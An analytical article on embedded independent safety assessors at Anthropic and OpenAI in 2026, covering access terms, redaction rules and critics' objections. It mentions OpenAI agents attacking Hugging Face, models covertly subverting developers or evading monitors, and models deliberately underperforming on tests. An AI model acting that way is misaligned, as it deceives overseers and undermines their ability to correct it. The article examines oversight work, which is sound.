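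Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, except on those excluded subjects, Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model doesn't act as its developer intends. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

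Evaluators working with Anthropic fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may still require redactions. METR is in the highest tier.

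The terms were hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

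Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and would have to leave some things unreviewed.

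Krell is probably right that six people can't audit the whole company, but they can still investigate a few important questions well. Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that a regulator can examine a bank without the bank's consent, whereas Anthropic invited METR and decided what to offer. METR's right to criticise redactions gives Anthropic some reason to keep them reasonable, because a public complaint from an assessor it chose would be embarrassing.

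### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It was under pressure after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also see checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

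Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by assessing four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversive behaviour.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

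Apollo can query checkpoints and study records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that these records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

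METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitors but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right things. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

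| Assessor | Staff and length | Models and subject | Access to employees | Redactions and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no end date reported | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models; covert subversion | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
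| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | One large training run; misaligned behaviour | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected public and unreleased models; quality of alignment tests | Researchers who can provide context | No public results about models that stay inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Training runs; models' inner workings | Not reported | Mainly reports to OpenAI; some public findings |

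Apollo's rules for conversations with OpenAI employees are unusually detailed. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo could check the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If it found no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer said.

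Such a rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may be describing someone else's work. It also gives OpenAI a lot of influence over what the public learns. If readers know only that OpenAI refused to confirm something, they can't judge whether the omission is trivial or serious.

### Do the agreements meet OpenAI's promise?

In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics argue that the November agreements offer much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's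 staff discuss their work.

Von Arx argued that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. This is a serious objection, because an assessor can request only the records it knows about. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem privately would have good reason to stay silent.

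Mowshowitz's main complaint is that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices, so the two companies differ in what assessments can cover as well as in how many documents outsiders can read.

He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised much more.

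The researchers may resent being fired, which is a reason for caution about their account of OpenAI's motives. But their objection to the terms doesn't depend on trusting them, because Apollo has described its limits publicly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI apparently fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors.

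OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

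The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot and improve the terms later, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, especially after Anthropic had shown a month earlier that broader access was possible. By then, GovAI had also recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. An assessment that ends after six weeks or four months isn't continuous, although OpenAI could come closer by renewing its agreements.

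OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy that commitment. Altman asked for more than the accord requires, so OpenAI can meet the accord's terms and still fall short of what he promised.

### What embedded assessors can establish about ability

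Most of this work concerns alignment and safeguards, so it won't produce many capability scores. Apollo's reports may show whether OpenAI's models try to evade control, and Transluce's may show whether OpenAI's alignment tests work well. Neither is meant to show how well an unreleased model writes exploits or proves theorems.

A few projects come closer to assessing what the models can do. SecureBio's review at Anthropic covers a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where the model's abilities are central to the risk. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. At OpenAI, METR may run elicitation experiments on checkpoints from the training run it is studying. METR will use the experiments to look for misbehaviour, but they could also reveal abilities.

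Work on alignment can also help readers judge how far to trust existing scores. If Apollo found that models had secretly worked against their developers, readers would have more reason to suspect that a model with a low score had underperformed on purpose. If Apollo found no such behaviour, and good evidence that OpenAI would have noticed it, a low score would be more convincing. This reassurance would apply only to the models and periods that Apollo examined, and OpenAI may train a more capable model before Apollo publishes its reports.
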